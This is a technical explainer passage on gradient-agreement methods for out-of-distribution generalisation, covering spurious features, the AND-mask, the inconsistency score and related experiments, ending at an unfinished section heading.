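# Gradient agreement across training domains as a signal for out-of-distribution generalisation: AND-mask, SAND-mask, Fish and Fishr compared

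## What does it mean to compare gradients across domains?

Domain generalisation is the task of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, called *domains*, so that it also works on an *unseen domain* that contributed no training data. A domain might be a hospital, a country or a drawing style, and some papers call it an "environment". Since about 2020, several research groups have approached the task through gradients, which determine how a model's weights change during training. They compute a separate gradient for each domain and look at how far these agree, hoping that agreement indicates a pattern that will also hold in other domains. The AND-mask, the SAND-mask, Fish and Fishr are four such methods, and they differ mainly in what counts as agreement. *Gradient alignment* is the general name for any such agreement. It is a geometric term, unrelated to "AI alignment",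 which concerns the goals of AI systems.

### Cows, camels and the background

The standard example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The photographs might come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. The relationship between an animal's shape and its label is the same in both countries, so shape is an *invariant feature*. The background also predicts the label, but how well it does so varies by country, and in an unseen domain it may not predict the label at all or may predict the wrong one. Background is therefore a *spurious feature*, or "shortcut".

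This was a thought experiment. Later papers often credit the cow-and-camel task to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, but they did not train such a classifier. They ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. It recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but for each of two pictures of cows by the water, its top five labels included "beach" and not "cow". Their main measurement used automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A network that classified the animals had an error of 19.06% at camera locations from its training data and 41.04% at new locations with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the background cannot fully explain the increase.

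Those results date from 2018 and come from a network of that time. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that newer and much larger image encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, are still sensitive to backgrounds. It also gives a medical example of the problem, in which a classifier ties a disease to a particular scanner.

### Why ordinary training may settle on the background

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the pictures from all training domains and looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. If L_e(θ) is the loss on domain e for weights θ, and there are m domains, ERM minimises

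L(θ) = (1/m) · Σ_e L_e(θ).

Nothing in this formula distinguishes a hump from a sand dune.

Sometimes the spurious feature is the better predictor on the training data. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example with four binary features. One feature is right 93% of the time in every domain. Each domain also has its own feature, which is right 97% of the time there and 57% of the time elsewhere. A model trained with ERM on two of the domains put its largest weights on those domains' own features. It reached 97% accuracy in training and 57% on the third domain.

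*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows why ordinary training can rely on the background even when the invariant feature always predicts the label. For example, suppose a linear model has one weight for shape and one for background, both starting at zero, and each feature and the label are coded as +1 or −1. Shape always matches the label, and background matches it with probability p. At the start every example has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of feature times label. That average is 1 for shape and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for background.

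If the two countries supply equally many pictures, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, the pooled p is 0.85 and the background weight moves by 0.7 for every 1 that the shape weight moves. Later steps reduce the background's relative influence, but slowly, because gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's share of the output, relative to the shape's, fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. They also found a second, geometric cause that persists however long training lasts. Fitting many varied examples by shape alone takes large weights. A model can fit them with smaller weights if it uses the background for the majority and shape for the few animals on the less common background.

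Their proofs concern linear models. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a harsher result for a two-layer neural network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples and needs only a linear rule. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the more strongly it learns the shortcut, the more slowly it learns the true rule. Accuracy on the examples that break the shortcut tends to zero. The proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of these examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without unlearning the shortcut.

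Pooling and shuffling the data also destroys the information about what changes from one source to another, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. Keeping the two countries separate makes the difference between 80% and 90% visible. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, works only if the spurious correlation varies among the training domains. Gradient comparisons need this variation just as much, and the kind of variation matters. In the linear model above, the first step would move the background weight by 0.6 on the first country's data and by 0.8 on the second's, so the steps differ in size but have the same direction.

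### From one gradient to many

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, often many millions of them. Nudge one weight by a tiny amount and the loss changes a little; the ratio of the second change to the first is the slope of the loss in that weight. The *gradient*, written ∇L(θ), is the list of all these slopes, one entry per weight. A positive entry means that raising the weight would raise the loss, so training lowers that weight. A *gradient step* does this for all the weights at once:

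θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Training consists of a great many such steps.

The gradient for a single photograph is the *per-example gradient*. The average of these gradients over one country's photographs is that country's *domain gradient*, and ERM follows the average of the domain gradients. Each averaging step discards information about how the gradients differ, so the pooled gradient alone doesn't show whether the domains agreed or one outweighed the rest. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) started from this problem when they developed the AND-mask in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*.

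A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. The *Hessian* describes how that slope changes as the weights move. It is a table of the loss's second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight, and its diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight. Two domains can have identical gradients and very different Hessians. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss for both countries, so both gradients are zero, and moving one weight by a distance d raises the loss by ½d² in the first country and by 50d² in the second. Moving that weight by 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 in the first country and by 0.5 in the second. A full Hessian for a million weights has a trillion entries, so methods that rely on curvature approximate it.

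### Three ways of comparing

Take a model with only two weights and two training domains, A and B, whose domain gradients are

g_A = (0.9, 0.4) and g_B = (−0.7, 0.3).

Their average is (0.1, 0.35), which ERM uses for its update. The first entry is small because the two domains' gradients for that weight are large but have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel. The average alone doesn't distinguish this case from a weight that has little effect on the loss in either domain.

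*Sign agreement* compares gradient signs one weight at a time. Here the signs are + and − for the first weight and + and + for the second. A method that keeps only the entries with matching signs would replace the average with (0, 0.35), so the first weight would not change. The AND-mask and the SAND-mask build on this test.

The *gradient inner product* reduces the whole comparison to one number. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up:

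g_A · g_B = 0.9 × (−0.7) + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.63 + 0.12 = −0.51.

After a small step down A's gradient, the loss on B changes by about −η times the inner product of the two gradients, so a negative inner product means that a step that lowers the loss on A raises it on B. Shi and colleagues point out that when the inner product is positive, a step down either gradient improves both domains, and their method, Fish, favours weights at which it is large. Since the inner product also grows with the length of the gradients, researchers often divide it by the two lengths, here about 0.985 and 0.762. This gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction) and is about −0.68 here.

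With a learning rate of 0.1, the same arithmetic gives the approximate change in each domain's loss for different steps:

| Step along | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's gradient, (0.9, 0.4) | −0.097 | +0.051 |
| B's gradient, (−0.7, 0.3) | +0.051 | −0.058 |
| the average, (0.1, 0.35) | −0.023 | −0.0035 |
| second weight only, (0, 0.35) | −0.014 | −0.0105 |

The ordinary averaged step harms neither domain here, even though the cosine is strongly negative, but it gives most of the benefit to A. Dropping the first weight from the step makes the gains far more even and reduces average progress only slightly, from 0.01325 to 0.01225. The two training gradients alone cannot show whether more even gains on A and B predict performance on a third domain.

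Both comparisons use domain averages, so they miss disagreement inside a domain. Suppose three photographs from A have gradients of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the second weight, and three from B have −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, as before, and the sign test passes, even though the weight should move the other way for one photograph in B. The *gradient variance* measures this disagreement. For each weight, it is the sum of squared distances between the n per-example gradients and their average, divided by n − 1, which gives 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) argued in *Fishr* that the earlier gradient methods lose this information when they average by domain, and their own method compares the variances.

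### Two ways in which the unseen domain can differ

In the cow example the unseen domain contains familiar things in new combinations. Other test domains contain things that are new altogether. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave the two cases names and formulas. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the background or the drawing style, and write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the test data. *Diversity shift* comes from the set S of feature values that occur in only one of the two:

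D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

*Correlation shift* comes from the set T of values that occur in both, but with a different relation to the label y:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either the training or the test data. The usual example of diversity shift is PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model is trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. The usual example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in red or green. Colour correlates with the label in training, and the correlation reverses in the test data.

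When Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift for existing data sets, they found that most showed mainly one or the other. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction to sort benchmarks. Cows on sand are an example of correlation shift, whereas Ye and colleagues place Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera benchmark usually cited beside that example, among the data sets where diversity shift dominates. Comparing gradients can help detect an unreliable link between background and label if that link varies among the training domains, but it can't detect a feature that appears in no training picture, such as a pencil stroke.

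### Earlier uses of gradient agreement

Earlier papers used the inner product for other purposes. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used it to keep a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. The method stores a few examples of each past task and computes each task's gradient on them before every update. If the new task's gradient has a negative inner product with any of these, the method replaces it with the nearest vector that has no negative inner product with them. With A as the new task and B as the old one, A's gradient of (0.9, 0.4) would become roughly (0.28, 0.66), and a step along it would, to a first approximation, leave the loss on B unchanged. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) applied the inner product to pairs of single examples as a diagnostic, calling a network "stiff" if a step on one example also lowers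 the loss on another. Stiffness between images of the same class was high early in training and fell towards zero once overfitting set in. The validation images came from the same data sets as the training images, so this finding concerns generalisation without a change of domain.

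## Why might agreement across domains mark a feature that generalises?

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In the first book, arrows on the diagrams give away the winning moves. In the second, someone has written in the solutions by hand. A student can solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and reading the notes in the other, or by learning to play chess. Testing the student on more puzzles from the same two books would not show which strategy they had used, because both work there, whereas only knowing how to play chess helps with a third book.

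The strategies do differ in whether the student would have learned the same thing from either book alone. The student can learn to follow arrows only from a book that has them, but can learn chess from either. Parascandolo and colleagues use the term "patchwork" for a solution that combines different tricks from different domains. They hypothesise that patchwork solutions fail in new domains, and that comparing the training domains can reveal them.

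### Averaging as a logical OR

Ordinary training does little to stop a network from learning a patchwork of patterns that each fit only some examples. It computes each example's gradient separately, and within a single example every pattern looks relevant, even a spurious one. Whether the network learns shared patterns therefore depends on how training combines the gradients, and ordinary training averages them.

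Suppose a network trains on two books, one marked with arrows and the other with handwritten notes, and has one weight for each kind of mark. The first book's gradient is (−1, 0) and the second's is (0, −1), so training on either book alone would strengthen only the weight for that book's marks. The average gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), and a gradient descent step using it strengthens both weights. Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR, because the network learns a pattern if either book supports it. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry gives (0, 0). A product is large only if all its factors are large, so multiplication acts more like a logical AND.

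Averaging also favours whatever lowers the loss fastest. Training stops once the pooled loss is low enough, and if the model has already lowered it by using arrows and notes, very little gradient remains for learning chess. Parascandolo and colleagues propose accepting somewhat slower training in order to learn patterns that the domains share.

### The inconsistency score

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 2011 that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that they no longer explain what they did if their details are changed. Parascandolo and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement on the loss.

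Take weights θ* at which training on the pooled data has settled, and pick one domain, e. Now collect all the weights that one can reach from θ* along a continuous path on which the loss on e never differs from its value at θ* by more than a small amount ε. Call this set N_e. Judging by domain e alone, everything in N_e is about as good as θ*. The *inconsistency score* measures how different these weights can look to another domain, e′, taking the worst case over all pairs of domains:

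I_ε(θ*) = max over (e, e′) of max over θ in N_e of |L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ*)|.

A low score means weights that are interchangeable for one domain are nearly interchangeable for the others. A training algorithm has high *invariant learning consistency* if the solutions it reaches from random starting weights have low scores on average.

The score matches Deutsch's principle only loosely. If the loss is equally flat in every domain, the weights can vary a good deal while the score stays low. The score rises when a change in the weights affects the loss in one domain but not in another. The formula also compares the loss on e′ with the loss on e, so a domain with noisier labels raises the score even if its loss has exactly the same shape.

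### A patchwork in six weights

Parascandolo and colleagues give a small network as an example. Its target is a staircase: the correct output is 0 for small inputs x, climbs to 1 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, and climbs to 2 between x = 0.7 and x = 0.8. Domain A contains the inputs below 0.5 and domain B those from 0.5 to 1. The network adds up two smooth steps,

f(x) = σ(100x − 45) + σ(100x − 75), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

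(Their text prints 50 instead of 45, but their plot uses 45, which centres the first step on the first climb.) Each σ has an output weight, here 1, which makes six weights in all. The fit is good in both domains, with a mean squared error of about 0.003 in each if the inputs are spread evenly.

Suppose the output weight of the second step changes from 1 to −0.5. Domain A contains no input above 0.5, and the second step is practically zero for inputs up to that point, so the loss on A changes by far less than a billionth. In B, the output for large x falls from 2 to 0.5, and the error rises to about 1.06. Even a change a million times larger would barely affect the loss on A, so the full score is enormous.

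The score is therefore high, as intended, for a solution that Parascandolo and colleagues would not expect to generalise. However, this network has learned nothing spurious and gives the right answers in both domains. Its score is high because A's data contain no information about the second step. A high score seems hard to avoid for any flexible network that fits the whole staircase. High scores can thus result from domains that cover different inputs, as well as from shortcuts like the arrows.

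### From curvature to a geometric mean

Near a minimum the score has a simple form. Suppose that A and B both have zero loss at θ*, that d_i is the distance of weight i from its value there, and that the Hessians are diagonal, so that each weight contributes to the loss separately. Write λ_i^A and λ_i^B for the curvatures. Then

L_A = ½ Σ_i λ_i^A · d_i² and L_B = ½ Σ_i λ_i^B · d_i².

The task is to make L_B as large as possible while keeping L_A at or below ε. Let s_i = ½ λ_i^A · d_i² be the part of A's loss that comes from weight i. In these terms, L_A = Σ_i s_i and L_B = Σ_i (λ_i^B / λ_i^A) · s_i. The worst case spends the whole allowance ε on the weight with the largest ratio λ_i^B / λ_i^A. Swapping A and B gives the other half of the score, so

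I_ε(θ*) = ε · max_i max(λ_i^B / λ_i^A, λ_i^A / λ_i^B).

The score is ε times the largest curvature ratio. If domain A has curvatures (0.05, 1) and domain B has (1, 0.05), the largest ratio is 20, so the score is 20ε. With ε = 0.01, the first weight can move by 0.63 before A's loss reaches 0.01, and by then B's loss is 0.2.

This disagreement is not visible in the pooled loss. Its curvature is the arithmetic mean of the two domains' curvatures, which is 0.525 for both weights. It would be the same if each domain had curvatures of (0.525, 0.525) and a score of only ε. The geometric mean, √(0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.224, does reflect the disagreement, because it equals the arithmetic mean when the two curvatures are the same and falls further below it the more they differ.

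This matters for training because curvature sets the speed of gradient descent. In the quadratic case, each ordinary step multiplies the distance d_i by 1 minus η times the mean curvature. Using the geometric mean instead would slow training down for exactly those weights on which the domains disagree, here to about 43% of the usual rate. Nor does one need the Hessians to do it. The gradient of domain e for weight i is λ_i^e · d_i, and for positive d_i the geometric mean of the two gradients is

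√(λ_i^A d_i · λ_i^B d_i) = √(λ_i^A λ_i^B) · d_i,

which is the gradient of a loss with the geometric mean curvature. For negative d_i the same holds with a minus sign.

In this simple setting, the geometric mean changes only the speed of training, which reaches the same minimum, with the same inconsistency score, either way. The argument holds only if the loss has several minima or training stops early, so that slowing down one pattern lets another take its place. The derivation also assumes diagonal Hessians. Parascandolo and colleagues defend this assumption by citing earlier work that found the Hessians of neural networks to be strongly dominated by their diagonals at the end of training.

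Away from a shared minimum, two domain gradients can have opposite signs, like the 0.9 and −0.7 in the earlier example, so their geometric mean is undefined. *SAND-mask* (2021) repeats the OR-and-AND argument and treats matching signs as the condition for taking a geometric mean. The AND-mask applies this condition but does not compute the geometric mean.

### An error in the published bound

Parascandolo and colleagues also link the score to the two means through a bound. Let R be the determinant of the arithmetic-mean Hessian divided by that of the geometric-mean Hessian. For diagonal matrices, R is the product over all weights of arithmetic mean divided by geometric mean. Both the preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 state that

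I_ε(θ*) ≤ 2ε · R².

This bound is false. For a single weight with curvatures 1 and 100, the score is 100ε. The curvatures have an arithmetic mean of 50.5 and a geometric mean of 10, so R = 5.05 and the bound is about 51ε. With one weight, the bound fails whenever the curvatures differ by a factor of more than about 2.4.

The slip is in the last step of the proof, which bounds the square root of the score by a multiple of 2R. Squaring that gives 4R², and the correct result is

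I_ε(θ*) ≤ 4ε · R².

For curvatures 1 and 100 this gives 102ε, just above the true score, and no constant smaller than 4 works in general. The mistake doesn't show up in the example with curvatures (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05), because R multiplies over the weights and makes the printed bound about 61ε, well above the true score of 20ε. For the same reason, even the corrected bound is very loose for larger models. Ten weights whose curvatures each differ by a factor of 4 have a score of 4ε but a bound of about 347ε. The main argument still holds, because the exact formula with the largest ratio is correct and doesn't need the bound.

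### The causal version

In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead start with a model that already ignores the background and work out what its gradients must look like.

They assume that two groups of hidden factors produce every image: core factors, such as the kind of animal, which determine the label, and non-core factors, such as background and style, which do not. These factors produce images and labels in the same way in every domain, and only how often they occur together changes. For the result about gradients, they make the stronger assumption that the core factors have the same distribution in every domain. In the cow example, both countries would need the same mix of animals.

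If a model gives the same output for any two images with the same core factors, its average loss depends only on which core factors occur and how often. Under these assumptions, that loss is the same in every domain. Zhang and colleagues call a model *strongly causal-invariant* if it still ignores the non-core factors after any small change to its weights. The domain losses of such a model are equal throughout a small region around its current weights, so their slopes there, which are the domain gradients, are also equal.

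They also have equal curvatures, so the inconsistency score cannot exceed ε as long as N_e stays inside that region. The same reasoning applies to the spread of per-example gradients, which Fishr compares, because each example's gradient then depends only on its core factors and label, which have the same distribution in every domain.

The assumptions are demanding. Suppose a model ignores the background and has an average loss of 0.1 on cows and 0.3 on camels. Its loss is 0.2 in a country with equal numbers of both and 0.14 in a country where 80% of the animals are cows. The losses differ, and the gradients generally will too, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

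Strong causal invariance is even harder to satisfy. In the earlier linear model, which has one weight for shape and one for background, shape always matches the label. When the background weight is zero, the model ignores the background, but even the slightest change to that weight makes the output depend on the background again. The two countries' gradients for this weight are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, as they were at the start of training, and they become equal only in the limit where both vanish. So the desired model does not have equal domain gradients. The result applies only to networks in which no small change to the weights would make the output depend on the background, for instance because a frozen early layer has removed the background.

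Zhang and colleagues proved that strong invariance implies equal gradients, but the converse does not hold. Methods such as the AND-mask, Fish and Fishr rely on something like the converse, that pushing gradients together makes a model invariant. Zhang and colleagues describe conditions of this kind as necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the background were equally reliable in two otherwise identical countries, the gradients from the two countries would match even at weights that rely heavily on grass.

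A model can be fully invariant and still predict badly, for example by giving every picture the same label regardless of background. For the best possible performance in a new domain, Zhang and colleagues also require that the model has the lowest achievable training loss and that every core factor in the new domain occurs in training.

### What counts as a domain, and the step to a new one

The amount of disagreement between domains depends on how one divides the data. Arjovsky and colleagues needed two countries to detect that grass is unreliable, but Parascandolo and colleagues argue that the first country would be enough if every picture counted as its own domain. Only 80% of the cows there are on grass, so grass cannot be what makes something a cow, whereas every picture labelled "cow" should contain a cow. In the linear model, all the pictures push the shape weight in the same direction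 from the first step, but a minority push the background weight the opposite way from the rest. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that treating each picture as a domain is a much stricter notion of invariance. If some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, training might discard the features of cows as well.

However the domains are divided, the inconsistency score compares only the training domains, and only around one minimum. Suppose A and B share a minimum and both have curvatures of (1, 1) there, so that the score is ε, its lowest possible value. An unseen domain C could have curvatures of (1, 100) at that point, or a minimum somewhere else, and the score would still be ε. To generalise from A and B to C, one has to assume that what stays the same across the training domains will also stay the same in the new one. This is plausible if C differs from A and B in the same ways that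 they differ from each other. But if every puzzle in both chess books happened to begin with a check, always starting with a check would work for both books and might fail for a third.

In large networks, the score may also fail to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. When the loss on A is completely flat in some direction and the loss on B is not, the curvature ratio is infinite, and so is the score. A network with far more weights than training examples typically has many such directions, so its score could be enormous even if it has learned the invariant feature. Parascandolo and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training networks with the AND-mask, rather than by checking whether solutions with lower scores do better in new domains.

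## How does the AND-mask work?

The AND-mask computes the average gradient as in ordinary training, then sets an entry to zero if too few domains agree on its sign. Parascandolo and colleagues arrived at this rule by simplifying the geometric mean, which is awkward to use in a real network.

### From the geometric mean to a mask

The geometric mean is undefined when domain gradients have opposite signs. It is also very strict, because if a weight's gradient is exactly zero in one domain, the whole product is zero and the weight doesn't change, even if all the other domains agree. Computing the mean reliably also requires logarithms, which take extra time.

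The exact size of the geometric mean often makes little difference. Many networks train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. If a weight's geometric mean is always a fifth of its arithmetic mean, Adam takes practically the same steps with either. Whether an entry is zero still matters, so Parascandolo and colleagues kept only the zeros. They set an entry to zero when its signs conflict by more than a chosen amount, and use the arithmetic mean otherwise.

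Because of this simplification, the argument that connects the geometric mean to the inconsistency score does not apply to the AND-mask. In the earlier example with curvatures (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05), both domains share a minimum, so their gradients always have the same sign in each weight. The geometric mean would slow training here, but the AND-mask has no effect, because it acts only on weights whose gradients have opposite signs in different domains.

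### One update, step by step

Write g_e,j for the entry of domain e's gradient that belongs to weight j, and d for the number of domains. The mask is

m_j = 1 if |Σ_e sign(g_e,j)| ≥ τ · d, and m_j = 0 otherwise,

where sign is +1 or −1 (or 0 for an entry of exactly zero) and the agreement threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. If no entry is exactly zero, at least d(1 + τ)/2 domains must share a sign. An update then has these steps:

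1. Compute the gradient of each domain on a batch of its examples.
2. Average the domain gradients.
3. For each weight, add up the signs and set the average to zero if the sum is too small.
4. Optionally, enlarge the surviving entries.
5. Pass the result to the optimiser in place of the ordinary gradient.

The two domain gradients used earlier are (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.7, 0.3). Their signs add up to 0 for the first weight and 2 for the second, so any τ above zero gives a masked gradient of (0, 0.35).

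The optional rescaling step compensates for the masked gradient being smaller. It multiplies the surviving entries in each layer by the number of weights in that layer divided by the number that survived. If the two weights above form one layer, the factor is 2 and the update becomes (0, 0.7). In a layer where 10 of 1,000 weights survive, the factor is 100. Parascandolo and colleagues found that rescaling helped in several experiments, but they suspect that very large layers need a milder version.

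A masked weight keeps its current value. Initial weights are random, so some neurons respond to shortcuts by chance, and the mask alone doesn't remove that response. L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights, help by shrinking the weights that cause it towards zero.

### What the threshold can do

When there are few domains, the sum of signs can take only a few values, so many different thresholds produce the same mask. With three domains, the absolute value of the sum is 1 or 3, unless an entry is exactly zero. A threshold τ of up to 1/3 therefore lets every gradient entry through, and any higher threshold requires all three domains to agree, so a search over τ between 0.4 and 0.9 would compare identical methods.

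The number of domains also determines how many gradient entries pass by chance. If the signs are random, they match across all d domains with probability 2 · (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

| Domains | Threshold | Agreement required | Share of random entries that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0 | both | 1/2 |
| 3 | above 1/3 | all three | 1/4 |
| 4 | above 0, up to 1/2 | at least three | 5/8 |
| 4 | above 1/2 | all four | 1/8 |
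| 32 | 1/2 | at least 24 | 0.7% |
| 32 | above 15/16 | all 32 | about 5 in 10 billion |

On PACS, the AND-mask compares gradients from only three training domains. If the gradients in a network with a million weights were purely random, about 250,000 entries would still pass the strictest possible test, which requires the same sign in every domain. With 32 domains, probably none would.

More domains also make it harder for useful entries to pass, because each domain's gradient comes from a small batch and is noisy. Suppose a weight belongs to an invariant feature and each domain's gradient has the correct sign 95% of the time. All the signs match in about 86% of updates with three domains, but in only 19% with 32. A lower threshold restores much of this signal but lets in more noise.

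### Random gradients

Parascandolo and colleagues consider the case where there is nothing to learn. They assume n weights and d domains, with every entry of every domain gradient drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Averaging cancels some of this noise, and they prove that the expected squared length of the whole averaged gradient is nσ²/d, which halves when the number of domains doubles.

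With the AND-mask, the expected squared length shrinks exponentially, roughly like n/c^d for some c between 1 and 2. The required share of agreeing domains, r, must stay above one half as d grows. The final rate in their proof contains a slip, but the binomial probabilities behind it give

c = 2 · r^r · (1 − r)^(1−r).

If gradient signs are random, each added domain divides a weight's chance of passing the mask by a certain factor on average. With many domains, this factor is 2 if all domains must agree on the sign, about 1.21 if 80% must agree, and only about 1.02 if 60% must agree. In a simulation with 3,000 weights and an 80% requirement, the masked gradient was always exactly zero once there were more than 100 gradients to compare.

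When the mask requires unanimity, one can calculate the expected squared length exactly. With three domains, the mask reduces it modestly, from 0.33nσ² to 0.19nσ². With 32 domains, the mask makes it about 100 million times smaller.

Adam can undo this modest gain because it divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With three domains, the mask zeroes a purely random gradient entry three times out of four, but the surviving entries are larger than average, so the typical size of both the numerator and the denominator falls by only about a quarter. The division cancels this reduction, and the weight wanders about as far as it would without the mask. If all 32 of 32 domains must agree, the entry is almost always zero, so there is almost no gradient for Adam to scale up.

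### What the method converges to

If τ = 1, each gradient entry that the mask keeps has the same sign in every domain. A small enough plain gradient step therefore lowers the loss in every domain, unless the mask has removed every entry. Lower thresholds don't guarantee this, because the entries where a domain's sign is in the minority may raise its loss by more than the other entries lower it.

The pooled loss falls at any threshold. The masked gradient is part of the full gradient, so following it still leads downhill. Parascandolo and colleagues show that if the gradient cannot change too abruptly and the learning rate η is small enough, each full-batch step lowers the pooled loss L by at least η/2 times the squared length of the masked gradient. The loss cannot fall below zero, so these reductions have a limited total. Among the first k steps there must be one at which

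‖m ⊙ ∇L‖² ≤ 2L(θ⁰) / (ηk),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and θ⁰ denotes the starting weights. The masked gradient thus comes arbitrarily close to zero at some point in training.

However, training with the AND-mask can stall in a "dead zone", where the masked gradient is zero but the pooled loss is still high. If the domain gradients are (0.9, −0.4) and (−0.7, 0.5), their average is (0.1, 0.05), which ordinary training would follow. The AND-mask sets both entries to zero because the signs disagree, so the parameters don't change. The convergence result therefore applies only to the directions that the mask leaves open.

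### Spirals and shortcuts

The main experiment of Parascandolo and colleagues uses artificial data in which they know which features are invariant. Each example has 34 input numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Two of the numbers are the coordinates of a point on one of two interlocking spirals, and the spiral determines the class in every domain. This invariant mechanism requires a complicated, curved decision boundary.

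The other 32 numbers are a shortcut. Each domain has its own random vector, which is the shortcut for one class, and the same vector with reversed signs is the shortcut for the other. The 32 training domains have 1,280 examples each. Each test example has a random shortcut, so a network that relies on it does no better than chance.

The shortcut is the better solution by most usual standards. With 32 independent random vectors in 32 dimensions, one linear rule can classify all the training examples perfectly. This rule has a wide margin and small weights, is quick to learn, and also works on new examples from the training domains.

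Parascandolo and colleagues compared the AND-mask with ordinary training under common regularisers (dropout, L1, L2 and batch normalisation) and with two methods that use domain labels, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and DANN. DANN, introduced in 2016, trains a network to produce internal features from which a second network cannot identify the domain. They searched over settings for each method. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, and its best run used τ = 1. DANN and the ordinary networks did no better than chance. DANN can fail here because features that don't reveal the domain can still consist entirely of shortcuts.

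More domains eventually help ordinary training too. Usually no linear rule fits more than about 64 random vectors in 32 dimensions, but ordinary training did not switch to the spirals until there were 1,024 domains.

To test what the mask removes, Parascandolo and colleagues took randomly initialised networks and 16 domains and compared the average gradient with the mechanism's gradient, obtained by shuffling the shortcuts among the examples, and the shortcuts' gradient, obtained by shuffling the spiral coordinates. Without a mask, the shortcuts dominated the average gradient, which had a correlation of about 0.4 with the mechanism's gradient. Raising τ suppressed the shortcut signal, and near τ = 1 most of the surviving entries carried signal from the mechanism. Keeping only the entries with conflicting signs sharply reduced the correlation with the mechanism's gradient. The networks were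 untrained, so these measurements don't show how well the separation holds later in training.

The data suit the AND-mask unusually well. The shortcut values are equally likely to be positive or negative in each domain, so the gradients they produce have nearly random signs, and 32 random signs almost never match. In the linear cow-and-camel model, the background weight's gradient has the same sign in both countries, so the AND-mask would keep it at any threshold. The method also had some help from the test data, because Parascandolo and colleagues stopped a trial early if its training accuracy exceeded 97% while its test accuracy was below 60%.

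### The mask depends on the coordinates

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) independently tested the AND-mask on small linear problems, including a linear version of the spirals. They used three training domains, with five invariant and five spurious input features, and chose all settings using held-out data from the training domains. On the spiral-like problem, the AND-mask misclassified 32% to 36% of the test examples, depending on the domain, compared with 47% or 48% for ordinary training. The results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With about six domains, the AND-mask came close to the lowest possible error.

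Rotating the inputs made each input number a mixture of invariant and spurious features. This left the information in the data unchanged, but the AND-mask's error rose to between 45% and 49%, and adding domains no longer helped. IRM also did well with more domains, and rotation did not harm its performance.

Rotating the coordinates can change what the AND-mask keeps. Suppose two domains have the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). They agree on the first weight and disagree on the second, so the AND-mask keeps (1, 0), which is also the ordinary average. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradients into about (2.12, 0.71) and (−0.71, −2.12). The signs conflict in both entries, so the mask removes everything, although the two domains still share the same direction and ordinary averaging would keep it.

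Rotation does not always harm the AND-mask. On a regression problem whose inputs included both causes and effects of the target, the AND-mask's error was close to the best possible with or without rotation. On a linear version of the cow-and-camel problem, the AND-mask was no better than ordinary training, with errors of 42% to 49% compared with 40% to 47%. Aubin and colleagues tested only linear models, but the AND-mask depends on the choice of coordinates in any network, because nothing guarantees that the network will use separate weights for invariant and spurious features.

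### Treating every image as a domain

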